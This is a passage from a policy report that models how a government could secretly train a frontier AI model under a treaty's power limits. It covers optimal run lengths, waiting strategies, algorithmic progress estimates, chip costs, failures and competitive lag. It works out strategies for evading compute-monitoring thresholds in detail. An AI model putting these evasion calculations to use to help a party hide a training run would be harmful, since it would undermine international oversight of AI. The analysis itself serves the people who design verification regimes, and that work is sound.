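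More than four-fifths of the combined rate in that case comes from algorithms. If the treaty stopped algorithmic progress entirely and left Rahman's other two rates alone, the best length would be over 11 years. A treaty that succeeds in freezing research therefore removes one of the main reasons not to train slowly in secret. (Rahman also expects longer operations to be easier to catch, which pushes the other way.)

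### Whether developers behave this way

The formula gives the length a developer should choose if compute by a deadline is all that matters. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post written for a research mentoring programme in spring 2023, tests whether developers follow the formula and concludes with over 95% confidence that they had not done so in the past.

The post starts from 746 runs in Epoch AI's records, of which 95 had enough information to use. The longest lasted six months (4,320 hours), which rules out the shortest of the model's limits at the time, 5.4 months, but is consistent with the others.

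The relation between run length and hardware fits the model much worse. If developers were trading time against newer chips, runs on better hardware should have been shorter. No such relation appeared within any year except 2016, when the sample had four runs. The average run used a chip 2.54 years old, with roughly half the computing per dollar of the best available. In runs above 10^20 FLOP, the chips averaged 3 years old. People connected with EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, said progress was too hard to predict to plan around.

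The trade also might not arise, because new chips come out every one to two years and a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks will usually end up with the same ones. And since a company can keep using its chips after the run, it loses less by buying them late than it would in the model.

In a reply under the post, Sevilla said that newer data showed training runs getting about 30% longer each year over the past decade. Recent large runs have lasted up to 90 days, so runs would reach nine months by 2030 if that trend continued. He agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of a late release. But he still thought the argument was coherent, and expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold as long as progress continues at its recent pace.

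These positions are compatible. The 95 runs are good evidence that developers did not time their runs by this formula, but they can't show whether a run of a year or two would have been wasteful, because nobody in the sample tried one. A government evading a treaty would also have a reason to stretch its runs that none of these developers had, so the sample is a poor guide to what it would do. Someone designing a regime can use 1/g to measure how much a long run sets a cheat back, but it would be unwise to rely on it to predict that no one will attempt such a run.

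### When power is the limit

The model so far describes a developer limited by money, but a developer trying to stay under 10 MW is limited by power. A government could probably afford 7,700 chips, but drawing more than 10 MW would defeat the purpose of stretching out the run.

Electricity is a minor cost compared with the price of AI accelerators. Rahman puts the price of an H100 at $25,000, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it would use about $1,100 of electricity a year, including cooling. A commenter on the LessWrong copy suggested that electricity would cost more than the chips, but their example was a $60 graphics card.

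The derivation needs only one change. A site's speed is its power multiplied by the number of operations it gets from each unit of energy. The relevant hardware rate is therefore the growth of energy efficiency, written here as g_E, in place of the growth of computing per dollar. With algorithmic progress at rate g_A, the developer wants to maximise

**effective compute = power × E₀ × e^(g_E S) × A₀ × e^(g_A S) × (T − S)**

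Effective compute is training compute adjusted for the quality of the method, so that 10^26 FLOP with a method twice as good counts as 2 × 10^26. E₀ and A₀ are the efficiency of chips and methods at date zero. The same differentiation as before gives

**best length = 1/(g_E + g_A)**

The estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite for chips, 1.6 times a year, makes g_E equal to 0.47. Algorithmic progress of 3 times a year makes g_A equal to 1.10. The best length is then about 7.7 months, or 233 days. (This and the remaining calculations in this section are this report's own and follow from the stated rates.)

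Newer estimates of the yearly gain in energy efficiency are lower than 1.6 times. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4 times a year for leading chips, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which has entries up to September 2026, still gives roughly the same figure. For whole systems, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found an improvement of 1.34 times a year between 2019 and 2025. This counts the power used by the data centre as well as the chips, so it is arguably the right measure for a site under a power limit. The 1.9-fold gain from H100s to GB200s at Meta's site also works out at about 1.4 times a year if it took two years. The choice of figure makes little difference, since at 1.34 times a year the best length is 8.6 months instead of 7.7.

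Replacing chips during the run makes a longer run worthwhile. Under a fixed budget a developer gains nothing by this, because money spent on the first chips is gone. Power is different. When the developer switches off an old chip, its share of the 10 MW becomes available to a newer chip that does more with it. Hardware progress then no longer penalises an early start, and only the ageing of the training method does. If the developer could replace chips continuously, the best length would be

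**best length = ln(1 + g_E/g_A) ÷ g_E**

which is about 9.1 months at the same rates. Real replacement happens in batches and interrupts the work, so the achievable figure is probably somewhere between 7.7 and 9.1 months. The developer would also have to obtain a second set of chips without anyone noticing.

By this standard, the 380-day schedule for the reference run at 10 MW is about 1.6 times the best length for fixed chips. A developer who follows it gets 87% of the effective compute that the same 10 MW could have provided by the same date, a modest loss. The 1 MW schedule takes 10.4 years, which is 16 times the best length, and no sensible developer would start it.

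### Waiting, then training

A cheating government might want to use the power it can hide to train a model as good as the reference run's as soon as possible, rather than the best model it can by a given date. It would then have to decide how long to wait before starting.

*Simulations* (2012), an article on scientific computing, gives the relation for an ordinary calculation under Moore's law, and the same form works here. Let D be the time the run would take with today's chips and methods. After a wait of w, the run takes D × e^(−gw), where g is now the sum of g_E and g_A. The finishing time is

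**total time = w + D × e^(−gw)**

Each extra day of waiting shortens the training by gD × e^(−gw) days. Waiting pays as long as that is more than one day, in other words as long as the remaining run is longer than 1/g. The best plan is to wait until the run would take exactly 1/g and then start:

**wait = ln(gD) ÷ g**

**shortest total time = (1 + ln(gD)) ÷ g**

If the run would take less than 1/g today, the developer should start at once.

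At 10 MW, waiting saves little time. The developer should wait 114 days and then train for 233, finishing after 347 days instead of the 380 it would take if it started immediately. At 1 MW, it should wait about 21 months and then train for just under 8, finishing after 2.4 years instead of 10.4.

Most of the improvement at 1 MW comes from better algorithms. Over 21 months, chips become about 2.3 times as efficient and algorithms about 7 times, which together make the run 16 times as fast. The final run would need only about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP to match what takes 10^26 today, so it might no longer exceed a treaty limit set in FLOP. Scher and Thiergart expect algorithmic progress to allow dangerous training runs with less and less computation, and this would help developers who have little electrical power but are willing to wait.

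A lower power limit causes less delay if the developer waits before starting the run. For a run that starts today, cutting power tenfold makes the run ten times as long. With the optimal wait, it adds only ln(10)/g to the total time, including the wait, or about 18 months at these rates. A 100 kW site would need 3.9 years instead of 104, provided that newer chips had enough memory to hold the model. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, would take a total of 2.0 years at 10 MW and 3.4 years at 1 MW, compared with 5.2 and 52 years if it started today.

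So the long durations in the simple schedules overstate how much protection a power limit gives, at least while the rest of the world keeps making progress. A 1 MW limit delays a determined government by a couple of years.

The wait need not be idle either, since the developer could spend those months on the experiments that come before a final run.

### Changing the method halfway

The reasoning so far applies to a developer who must choose a training method at the start and keep it. Developers save copies of a half-trained model as they go, and can in principle load one onto new chips or continue training it with a new method. Commenters on the LessWrong copy disagreed about how well this works. One argued that an existing run can benefit from upgrades nearly as much as a new one. Another replied that new chips often work best with a different model shape or number format, and that some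 changes would make the old model useless.

The second commenter's best example is OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2. OpenAI kept changing the system's design during training, then trained a new version from scratch with the final design. The new version needed only 20% as much training and beat the old one in 98% of games. Continuing to train the old system had been expensive, but OpenAI could not have arrived at the final design without it.

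The two extremes are easy to calculate for the reference run:

| Plan | At 10 MW | At 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and change nothing | 380 days | 10.4 years |
| Wait, then train with fixed chips and method | 347 days | 2.4 years |
| Wait, then train with continuous chip replacement | 308 days | 2.3 years |
| Start now and adopt every new chip and method at no cost | 225 days | 1.8 years |

The last row is a lower bound that nobody could reach in practice, but it shows that being able to upgrade a run matters more at 10 MW than at 1 MW. At 10 MW, upgrading could save about four months compared with waiting. At 1 MW, the first years of training contribute so little that skipping them hardly matters. In the third row, the wait at 10 MW is only 31 days and brings the finish forward by about one day, so a developer who can replace chips may as well start immediately.

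### How fast training methods improve

The rate of algorithmic progress, 3 times a year, is both the least certain and the most important number in these calculations. Epoch AI gives a range of 2 to 6 times, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats that range from a 2024 study.

More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale of capability, compares their capability with their training compute, and gets a central estimate of 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50×. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses 10× a year, including the later stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He says his guess might change from day to day. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),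 a research group that favours strict limits on AI. It fits lines through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Such lines often rest on a handful of models, and Ho notes that the approach has sometimes produced absurd results, such as 30,000× a year.

Others think algorithms improve much more slowly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved by about 30% a year since 2018, excluding the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and one correction to how developers balance model size against data. The post's author says they have no experience training language models. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates improvement by a factor of about 1.6 a year, using the records of a public contest to train a small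 language model quickly with the data and model size held fixed.

Much of this disagreement is about what to count. The low figures leave out better training data, which Ho thinks accounts for most of the gains, and distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of a stronger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A hidden developer trying to match a known model would want all of these gains, so 3 times a year may be too low if the developer can use other people's data and models. An isolated project that had to make its own improvements might get closer to the low figures.

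Some algorithmic gains also grow with the size of the run. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over a decade for training runs of 10^16 FLOP, while an earlier estimate for the whole field was 22,000-fold. If so, some measured progress came from companies building bigger clusters, which let them get more out of ideas they already had. A developer limited to 10 MW or 1 MW can't do that. Ho converts the findings to an improvement of 2.23 times a year at 10^23 FLOP, but notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and anything above that is extrapolation.

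The next table shows how much depends on the choice. It keeps energy efficiency at 1.6 times a year and assumes fixed chips.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Estimate | Best length | Reference run at 1 MW, with the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 16 months | 4.1 years |
| 1.6x | Gundlach | 13 months | 3.5 years |
| 2.23x | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as converted by Ho | 9.4 months | 2.8 years |
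| 3x | Epoch AI | 7.7 months | 2.4 years |
| 6x | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 5.3 months | 1.8 years |
| 10x | Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | 4.3 months | 1.6 years |
| 60x | MIRI | 2.6 months | 1.1 years |

At the two lowest rates, the 10 MW developer should start immediately, and 380 days is within or close to the best range of run lengths. At the highest rate, a run of more than a few months is a serious mistake. The finishing times at 1 MW vary less because they depend partly on the logarithm of the rate. Even on the most sceptical estimate, a 1 MW developer can finish the reference run within about four years, compared with 10.4 years for one who starts now and changes nothing.

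### Whether new chips and methods reach the developer

This all assumes that a secret project can get whatever the rest of the world invents. A verification regime would try to prevent that, at least for chips. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips, inspecting chip factories, and agreeing on shared export controls. If those measures worked, a hidden site might be limited to chips its owner acquired before the treaty.

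Methods are harder to contain. Researchers publish many of them, and employees who change jobs take others with them. Scher and Thiergart count hundreds to thousands of experts with the skills to contribute to frontier AI or chip-making, and suggest checking that they are not working on covert projects. Such checks might slow the spread of unpublished methods, but a government could still learn others from published papers.

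| What reaches the developer | Reference run at 10 MW | Reference run at 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| New chips and new methods | 347 days | 2.4 years |
| New methods only | 377 days | 3.1 years |
| New chips only | 380 days | 5.5 years |
| Neither | 380 days | 10.4 years |

At 1 MW, cutting off new chips adds only about eight months to the time needed to finish, while cutting off new methods adds about three years. Chip controls may be more useful for preventing the developer from getting the first 770 chips. At 10 MW, neither cutoff makes much difference, since the developer can finish in about a year with the chips and methods it already has.

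The calculations also assume smooth progress, but chips arrive in generations, about every two years in Nvidia's case. The best wait at 10 MW is 114 days, so a new generation has only about a one in six chance of coming out during it. If none does, the developer gains about three days by waiting, and it would be reasonable to start immediately instead. Sevilla and colleagues expect such steps to change the best length by a few months without changing their main conclusions, but at 10 MW the entire wait is only a few months. At 1 MW the wait is long enough that a new generation will probably come out during it.

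Algorithmic progress may be even less regular. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute to the switch to the transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and data. A developer who waited 21 months between two such changes could gain less than expected. *Simulations* similarly warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Sevilla and colleagues think that uncertainty favours shorter runs, because a developer should avoid tying up resources for years. For a developer with a fixed goal, uncertainty also weakens the case for waiting to start, since a run that has started will at least finish.

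A treaty that slowed progress for everyone would have a much larger effect than bad luck with timing. Suppose algorithms improved by 50% a year and energy efficiency by 6%, borrowing Rahman's treaty rate for computing per dollar. The 10 MW developer would start at once and finish in 380 days, as before. The 1 MW developer would need 5.5 years instead of 2.4, even if it chose the best time to start. Slower progress makes a long run less wasteful, but it also removes the improvements that would have let a small site catch up. A regime that can reliably find sites above 1 MW would gain about three years from the slowdown, while one that can only find sites above 10 MW would gain almost nothing against a run of this size.

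## What ageing hardware costs a long run

The reference run takes 70 million chip-hours, or about 8,000 chip-years, whether the developer uses 32,500 chips for 90 days or 7,700 for 380. AI chips lose value quickly, so each chip loses more value over the longer run, which holds it more than four times as long, but that run needs less than a quarter as many chips.

If the owner charges every chip the same amount for each year of use, total depreciation doesn't depend on how long the run takes. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) puts the cost of an H100 at $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. A speed-per-dollar figure in Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025) implies about $45,000. Spread evenly over six years, $40,000 comes to about $6,700 per chip-year. At that rate, the reference run costs $53 million in depreciation, whether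 it takes three months or ten years.

People use "depreciation" for at least three kinds of loss. Chips wear out physically, their resale price falls, and using them has an opportunity cost, which is whatever they could have earned elsewhere or whatever better chips could have done in their place. The depreciation in company accounts doesn't measure any of these directly. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that it only spreads the purchase price over an assumed life, and that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs.

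### How long chips last

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta depreciate their AI hardware over roughly five or six years, according to Fortune (2026). Many technology companies lengthened these periods between 2020 and 2024. The National Law Review reports that in 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its own again. Amazon went from six years to five, and an Amazon finance chief quoted by the website ARPU attributed the change to the faster pace of AI development.

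The investor Michael Burry then disputed these accounting assumptions publicly, arguing that the real replacement cycle is two to three years. He estimates that the big cloud companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they stay useful that long. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) puts the economic life at only one or two years, while Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now expects eight years or more. Huang had earlier joked that nobody would take the H100's generation for free once its successor shipped. Both remarks are weak evidence because he was selling new chips each time.

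| Assumed life | Who uses or proposes it | Depreciation for the reference run, at any length |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 years | Critic quoted by Fortune | $160–320 million |
| 2–3 years | Burry | $107–160 million |
| 4 years | Berg and Ho | $80 million |
| 5–6 years | Large cloud companies | $53–64 million |
| 8 years | Huang | $40 million |

The assumed hardware lifetime changes the cost of the run by a factor of eight, but it barely changes the cost of stretching the run, because a shorter lifetime also makes the 90-day run more expensive.

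Data on physical wear support the longer hardware lifetimes. Zeoli collects replacement records from Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois. Its operators replaced six cards among 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) tracked for 895 days and 608 H100s tracked for 146 days. The annual replacement rates were 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100. The H100 rate seems to rest on only two cards, so the true rate could easily be 2% or more. Delta also works its cards less hard than a training cluster does, because Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that its A100s were busy only about half the time.

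Chips that worked harder have also lasted, though. Zeoli reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 of Nvidia's older V100s at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had an uncorrectable memory error of the usual kind. He traces the popular claim that chips fail after one to three years of heavy use to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed engineer.

At Delta's H100 rate, the reference run would wear out about 66 accelerators. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) prices a card without a server at $25,000–35,000, so replacing all 66 would cost about $2 million.

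### Buying or renting the chips

The totals do differ if the developer buys chips for one run and never uses them again. It then pays the full purchase price regardless of the chips' assumed useful life, and stretching the run saves a lot of money because it requires fewer chips. At $40,000 each, 32,500 H100s cost $1.3 billion and 7,700 cost $308 million.

A developer who can resell the chips, or move them to other work, saves much less by stretching. The table assumes that resale value falls by 18% a year, which is Zeoli's figure for the decline in A100 rental prices since 2020. Its rental rows start from $2.74 an hour, the price of completed H100 rentals on 16 October 2026 in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). (The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53.)

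| How the developer gets its chips | 32,500 for 90 days | 7,700 for 380 days | 770 for 10.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys them and never uses them again | $1,300 million | $308 million | $31 million |
| Buys them and resells them afterwards | $62 million | $58 million | $27 million |
| Rents at a constant price | $192 million | $192 million | $192 million |
| Rents while prices fall 18% a year | $187 million | $173 million | $81 million |

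Buyers also pay for electricity and space. At Zeoli's estimate of $0.40 an hour, these add about $28 million to the first two rows, again regardless of the run's length. The last column assumes that the chips survive for a decade, which is doubtful.

A secret project is probably closer to the first row than the second, because under a regime that tracks chips, its owner could hardly sell thousands of undeclared H100s second-hand. The owner could still use them for experiments or another hidden run, which would spread the cost. Either way, a cheat has a financial reason to stretch a run, so a regime designer shouldn't count on depreciation as a deterrent.

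Falling rents make a stretched run cheaper than one that starts at full size today, but waiting and then running at full size is cheaper still. A developer with 380 days to finish and no power limit could wait 290 days, then rent 32,500 chips for the last 90. This would cost about $160 million, compared with $173 million for the stretched run. The $13 million difference is a fair measure of how much depreciation adds to a renter's cost of stretching. It is small compared with the total, and a developer limited to 10 MW can't use the cheaper option.

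Rents also don't fall reliably. In Zeoli's account, an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $3.60 by early 2025 on the spot market, where customers rent without a long commitment. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* says most of the market had expected rents to keep falling after October as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing H100 rents up 35% since January. Every chip model the firm tracked rented for 9–143% more than it would have if rents had declined evenly over six years.

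If rents rose by 35% over the next year, the 380-day run would cost about $225 million and the 90-day run about $199 million. A developer could avoid the risk by fixing the price in advance. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports a Chinese provider's quote for a five-year lease at 84,000 yuan a month per server, only about 3% below a quote for a one-year lease in another region. Neither quote is a completed deal, but the small gap suggests that sellers don't expect rents to fall steeply.

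Prices for second-hand chips are much harder to establish than rents. Multiplayer.it cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data in which A100s and H100s keep far more of their value than three- or five-year depreciation implies, and newer B200s sell for 158% of their original price. In *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, Laurent (2026) found refurbished A100s at about $7,800 and a forum comment that put used ones at $2,000–4,000, but warned that such asking prices don't establish a market-wide discount. The resale row in the table is therefore the least certain. If H100s do hold their value, a developer who can sell them loses even less than that row shows, on either schedule.

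### The cost of not using better chips

A government that already owns its chips doesn't need to buy any for a secret run, but it gives up the income it could have earned from them. 70 million chip-hours at $2.74 an hour, less $0.40 an hour in running costs, would bring in about $164 million, however the hours are spread over time.

Newer chips usually reduce the income from older ones. According to SemiAnalysis, Blackwell chips now generate 30 times as many tokens per second on leading models as the H100's generation did a year earlier. Yet the price of one-year H100 contracts rose 40% from its low, because demand for computing grew faster than the supply of new chips.

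Older chips are therefore expensive for the work they do. In April 2026 the investor Tunguz put the rent of a B200, a Blackwell chip, at $4.95 an hour, $1.80 more than the previous generation's H200. The H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100, so the reference run would have cost about $220 million on H200s. If the B200 trains 2.4 times as fast, as the closely related GB200 did at Meta's site, the run would have cost about $145 million on B200s. A developer would rent the older chips only if it couldn't get enough of the new ones.

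This loss grows with the length of a run, since a longer run is more likely to be using old chips when better ones appear. The formula for the best run length already includes this loss as delay, so adding it again as depreciation would count it twice.

### Interruptions

Because the chips work in step, one failed chip or cable can stop the whole cluster until the operators replace it and reload the last saved copy of the model. The best-known count comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, a language model released in 2024. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. That is about one interruption for every 51,000 chip-hours.

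Of the 419 interruptions, 148 involved faulty accelerators and 72 involved their memory, which comes to about nine interruptions a year for every hundred chips. Zeoli notes that people often misread this as a 9% yearly failure rate for chips. The figure counts stopped jobs, and a restart fixes most memory errors.

Newer records show rates both above and below Meta's earlier one. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 accelerators, and estimates one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000. Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 B200s.

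| Cluster | Chip-hours per interruption | Interruptions during the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,384 chips (2024) | 51,000 | 1,400 |
| Meta, about 32,000 chips (2026) | 83,000 | 840 |
| Meta, 100,000 chips (2026, estimate) | 30,000 | 2,300 |
| Lablup, 504 chips (2026) | 39,000 | 1,800 |

The second row assumes eight chips per server. Meta's two recent rates differ by a factor of almost three, and Lablup's is based on a small count, but all four are within about a factor of two of the older figure. At that older rate, the reference run is interrupted about 1,400 times, however long it lasts. Interruptions occur every hour and a half on 32,500 chips, every six and a half hours on 7,700, and every two to three days on 770.

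If each stop lasts ten minutes, the total is about ten days, again regardless of the run's length. That is 11% of a 90-day run and under 3% of a 380-day run. The smaller cluster has about 1.8 million idle chip-hours during these stops, compared with 7.6 million for the larger one. Any training done since the last saved copy also has to be repeated, which adds to the lost time in both runs.

Salpekar and colleagues measured a restart time of ten minutes at nearly 100,000 chips. A stop that long every 18 minutes would leave only 44% of the time for training. Meta had to design a method that lets most of the cluster keep training while one part recovers, which raised the share to 80%. A stretched run doesn't need such an elaborate method. Reconnecting the chips, which is part of the restart, is also faster when there are fewer of them. It took 17 seconds at 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds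 at 98,000.

A less experienced operator would lose much more time. On Lablup's cluster, the median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when people did. At those rates, 1,400 interruptions would add 111 or 193 days, extending the 380-day run to about 16 or 19 months. The sample is small (12 series of automatic retries, of which a third succeeded), and the B200 was new at the time. Even so, skill at recovering from failures probably matters more to a hidden project's schedule than the age of its chips.

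Some faults slow a run down without stopping it. Lablup's operators repeatedly excluded certain servers because they had become slow, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. Other faults corrupt the results. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and finding each cause took between several hours and several days. A small secret team would have to diagnose such faults itself.

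### Repairs, spares and lost support

A short run can simply abandon its broken servers, whereas a long one has to repair them. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If that rate applies to whole servers, a 90-day run that repaired nothing would lose 6–14% of them by the end. A 380-day run would lose between about a fifth and a half. Over 10.4 years almost none would survive. (These failures are much more common than Delta's card replacements, partly because a server has many other parts that can break.)

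Spare servers can replace failed ones during repairs. Lablup kept three of its 63 servers in reserve, or about 5%. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's servers were available 99.5% of the time and projected that larger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover failures. That is about 400 to 1,500 extra chips for the 10 MW run and 1,600 to 6,500 for the 90-day run. The spares can stay switched off until needed, so they add little to the power draw, but a regime that tracks chips would count them.

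Declared data centres can send failed parts back to the manufacturer. A hidden site would have to keep its own spares, strip dead servers for parts, or buy replacements through intermediaries. It would also need maintenance staff for as long as the run lasts, any of whom could reveal the site.

None of this is a serious obstacle for a 380-day run on chips still in production, but a ten-year run would outlast the manufacturer's support. Zeoli notes that Nvidia removed the V100's generation from its programming software in August 2025, eight years after launch, and that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s after nine years. If the H100 followed the same pattern, it would lose support around 2030. The developer could keep using old software on chips that still worked, but it would get no more fixes from Nvidia and might struggle to run new training methods. A 1 MW run that started in 2026 and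 changed nothing would finish in about 2037, when its chip design would be 15 years old.

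## Competitive lag during a long run

Even if no chips fail, the 10 MW version of the reference run finishes 290 days after the 90-day version. This delay is the time the developer loses compared with its own faster plan. Competitive lag is the gap between the finished model and the best models others have by then.

The developer can calculate the delay in advance because it depends only on chips and power. The competitive lag also depends on what other developers do in the meantime. If they all stopped improving their models, the stretched run would still finish 290 days late, but the developer would not fall further behind them.

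### How far behind a stretched run finishes

Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and by September 2026 the top score was 166, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The increase from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is close to the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since September 2024. At that rate, competitors gain about 11 points in 290 days.

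OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) differ by 11 points, as do Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). Individual scores are uncertain by several points, so a gap of 11 is fairly clear but a gap of three or four may not mean much.

| Schedule for the reference run | Finishes after the 90-day version by | Extra lag at 14 points a year |
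|---|---|---|
| 21 MW, H100s | 90 days | 3 points |
| 10 MW, GB200s | 110 days | 4 points |
| 10 MW, H100s | 290 days | 11 points |
| 1 MW, after the best wait for new chips and methods | 2.2 years | 30 points |
| 1 MW, H100s, starting now | 10.2 years | 140 points |

GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, is 30 points ahead of GPT-4. The 140 points in the last row is only a rough indication, because nobody can reliably extend the trend for ten years, but a model trained for that long would clearly be obsolete.

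This lag adds to any lag the developer would have had anyway. A developer that starts a year behind the leaders and stretches its run to 380 days ends up about 21 months behind. The leaders may also be further ahead than public scores suggest because, as Epoch AI notes, they don't always release their most capable models.

### Whether a download would be just as good

Some developers publish the parameters of their models, so that anyone can download and run them. If these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, a developer whose hidden run lags further behind would spend about $308 million on chips, train for over a year, and risk discovery to get a model no better than one it could have downloaded for free.

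For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

Those two figures don't quite match, since the best models gain fewer than 5 points in four months. They differ because Epoch AI uses a lenient test, in which an open model has caught up if it beats the older one in at least 5% of simulated re-scorings. If the open model's central score has to be higher than the older model's, the gap grows to six months, which fits the 8 points much better.

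If the 90-day version of the reference run would have matched the best models of its day, the developer could extend it by four to six months before the best downloadable model overtook it, for a total of about 210 to 270 days. On H100s, a run of that length would draw 14 to 18 MW. The 10 MW run takes 380 days on H100s, so its model would be about 3 points worse than the best downloadable model. On GB200s, the 10 MW run takes only 200 days, and its model would probably be slightly better than the best downloadable one.

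Other measurements put the gap at three to seven months. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch AI thinks its four-month figure may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, where developers can't practise on the questions.

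Epoch AI's records also suggest that training an open-weight model doesn't require a stretched run. Epoch AI lists Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, at about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April, at 9.7 × 10^24. A 10 MW site full of H100s could do the computation for either in three to six weeks. A hidden developer as skilled as these companies could therefore use the rest of the 380 days to go well beyond these models. A stretched run compares worst with downloading an open-weight model when the developer has the computing power but not the skill.

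There are two main replies to the open-weight argument. The first is that an international agreement might stop new open releases, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario described below, where companies publish their research but keep their models' parameters private. The best downloadable model would then stop improving. If releases stopped on the day the hidden run began, the run's model would finish at least 8 points ahead of anything the developer could have downloaded, on the same assumption about the 90-day version. But the old models would still exist, and one commenter on the scenario worries that newly published techniques could make them dangerously capable. A cheating developer might then get further by continuing to train an old model than by starting from scratch.

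The other reply is that some actors want a model that nobody else has shaped or can inspect. A military buyer can't easily tell from a model's parameters whether the original developer planted hidden behaviour. Rivals can also download the same model, look for its weaknesses and prepare defences against it. The buyer could train the model further to stop it refusing certain requests, but the original would still be public. An intelligence service may therefore have reason to train its own model, even if it is weaker.

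### A company in an open market

Lag strongly deters a company that sells access to a general-purpose model from stretching a training run. Its customers can compare models and switch, and few would pay for one that is 11 points behind the best and slightly worse than a free one. The company's only gain from the stretched run is freedom from a reporting duty, which is unlikely to be worth nine months of sales.

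A small stretch causes little lag. A company planning a 90-day run at 12 MW could get under a 10 MW threshold by taking 108 days. The extra 18 days would set it back by less than one point. Regulators should therefore expect some companies to plan runs just below a threshold, but not to cut their power by three-quarters to get below one.

### A state in a race

Stretching a training run means slowing down alone, which a state has even less reason to do if it believes a rival is racing to build better AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander describes American analysts who insist that China will carry on with its research if the United States slows or regulates AI alone.

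How much a lag harms such a state depends on what the missing capability does. An OpenAI paper on international security lists several features of AI to examine, including capability thresholds that would change who can deter whom, and how a technology spreads and advantages erode. A nine-month lag could be very serious if a rival can cross such a threshold first, but it matters less if the rival's methods leak within weeks.

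A racing state also has far more computing power than a 10 MW site can power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If all could work together at the usual utilisation, they would finish the reference run in about 25 hours. The 7,700 chips at a 10 MW site are under 0.3% of the estimated total. A government might keep such a site as a reserve in case its main data centres were attacked, but it would be a poor way to compete.

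### A state secretly breaking an agreement

An agreement that slows competitors too removes most of the lag. Under Rahman's treaty assumptions, chips, methods and spending together improve at less than a fifth of their normal rate, and a run is worth continuing for up to 740 days. If gains on the index slowed in proportion, competitors would gain about 2 points in 290 days instead of 11.

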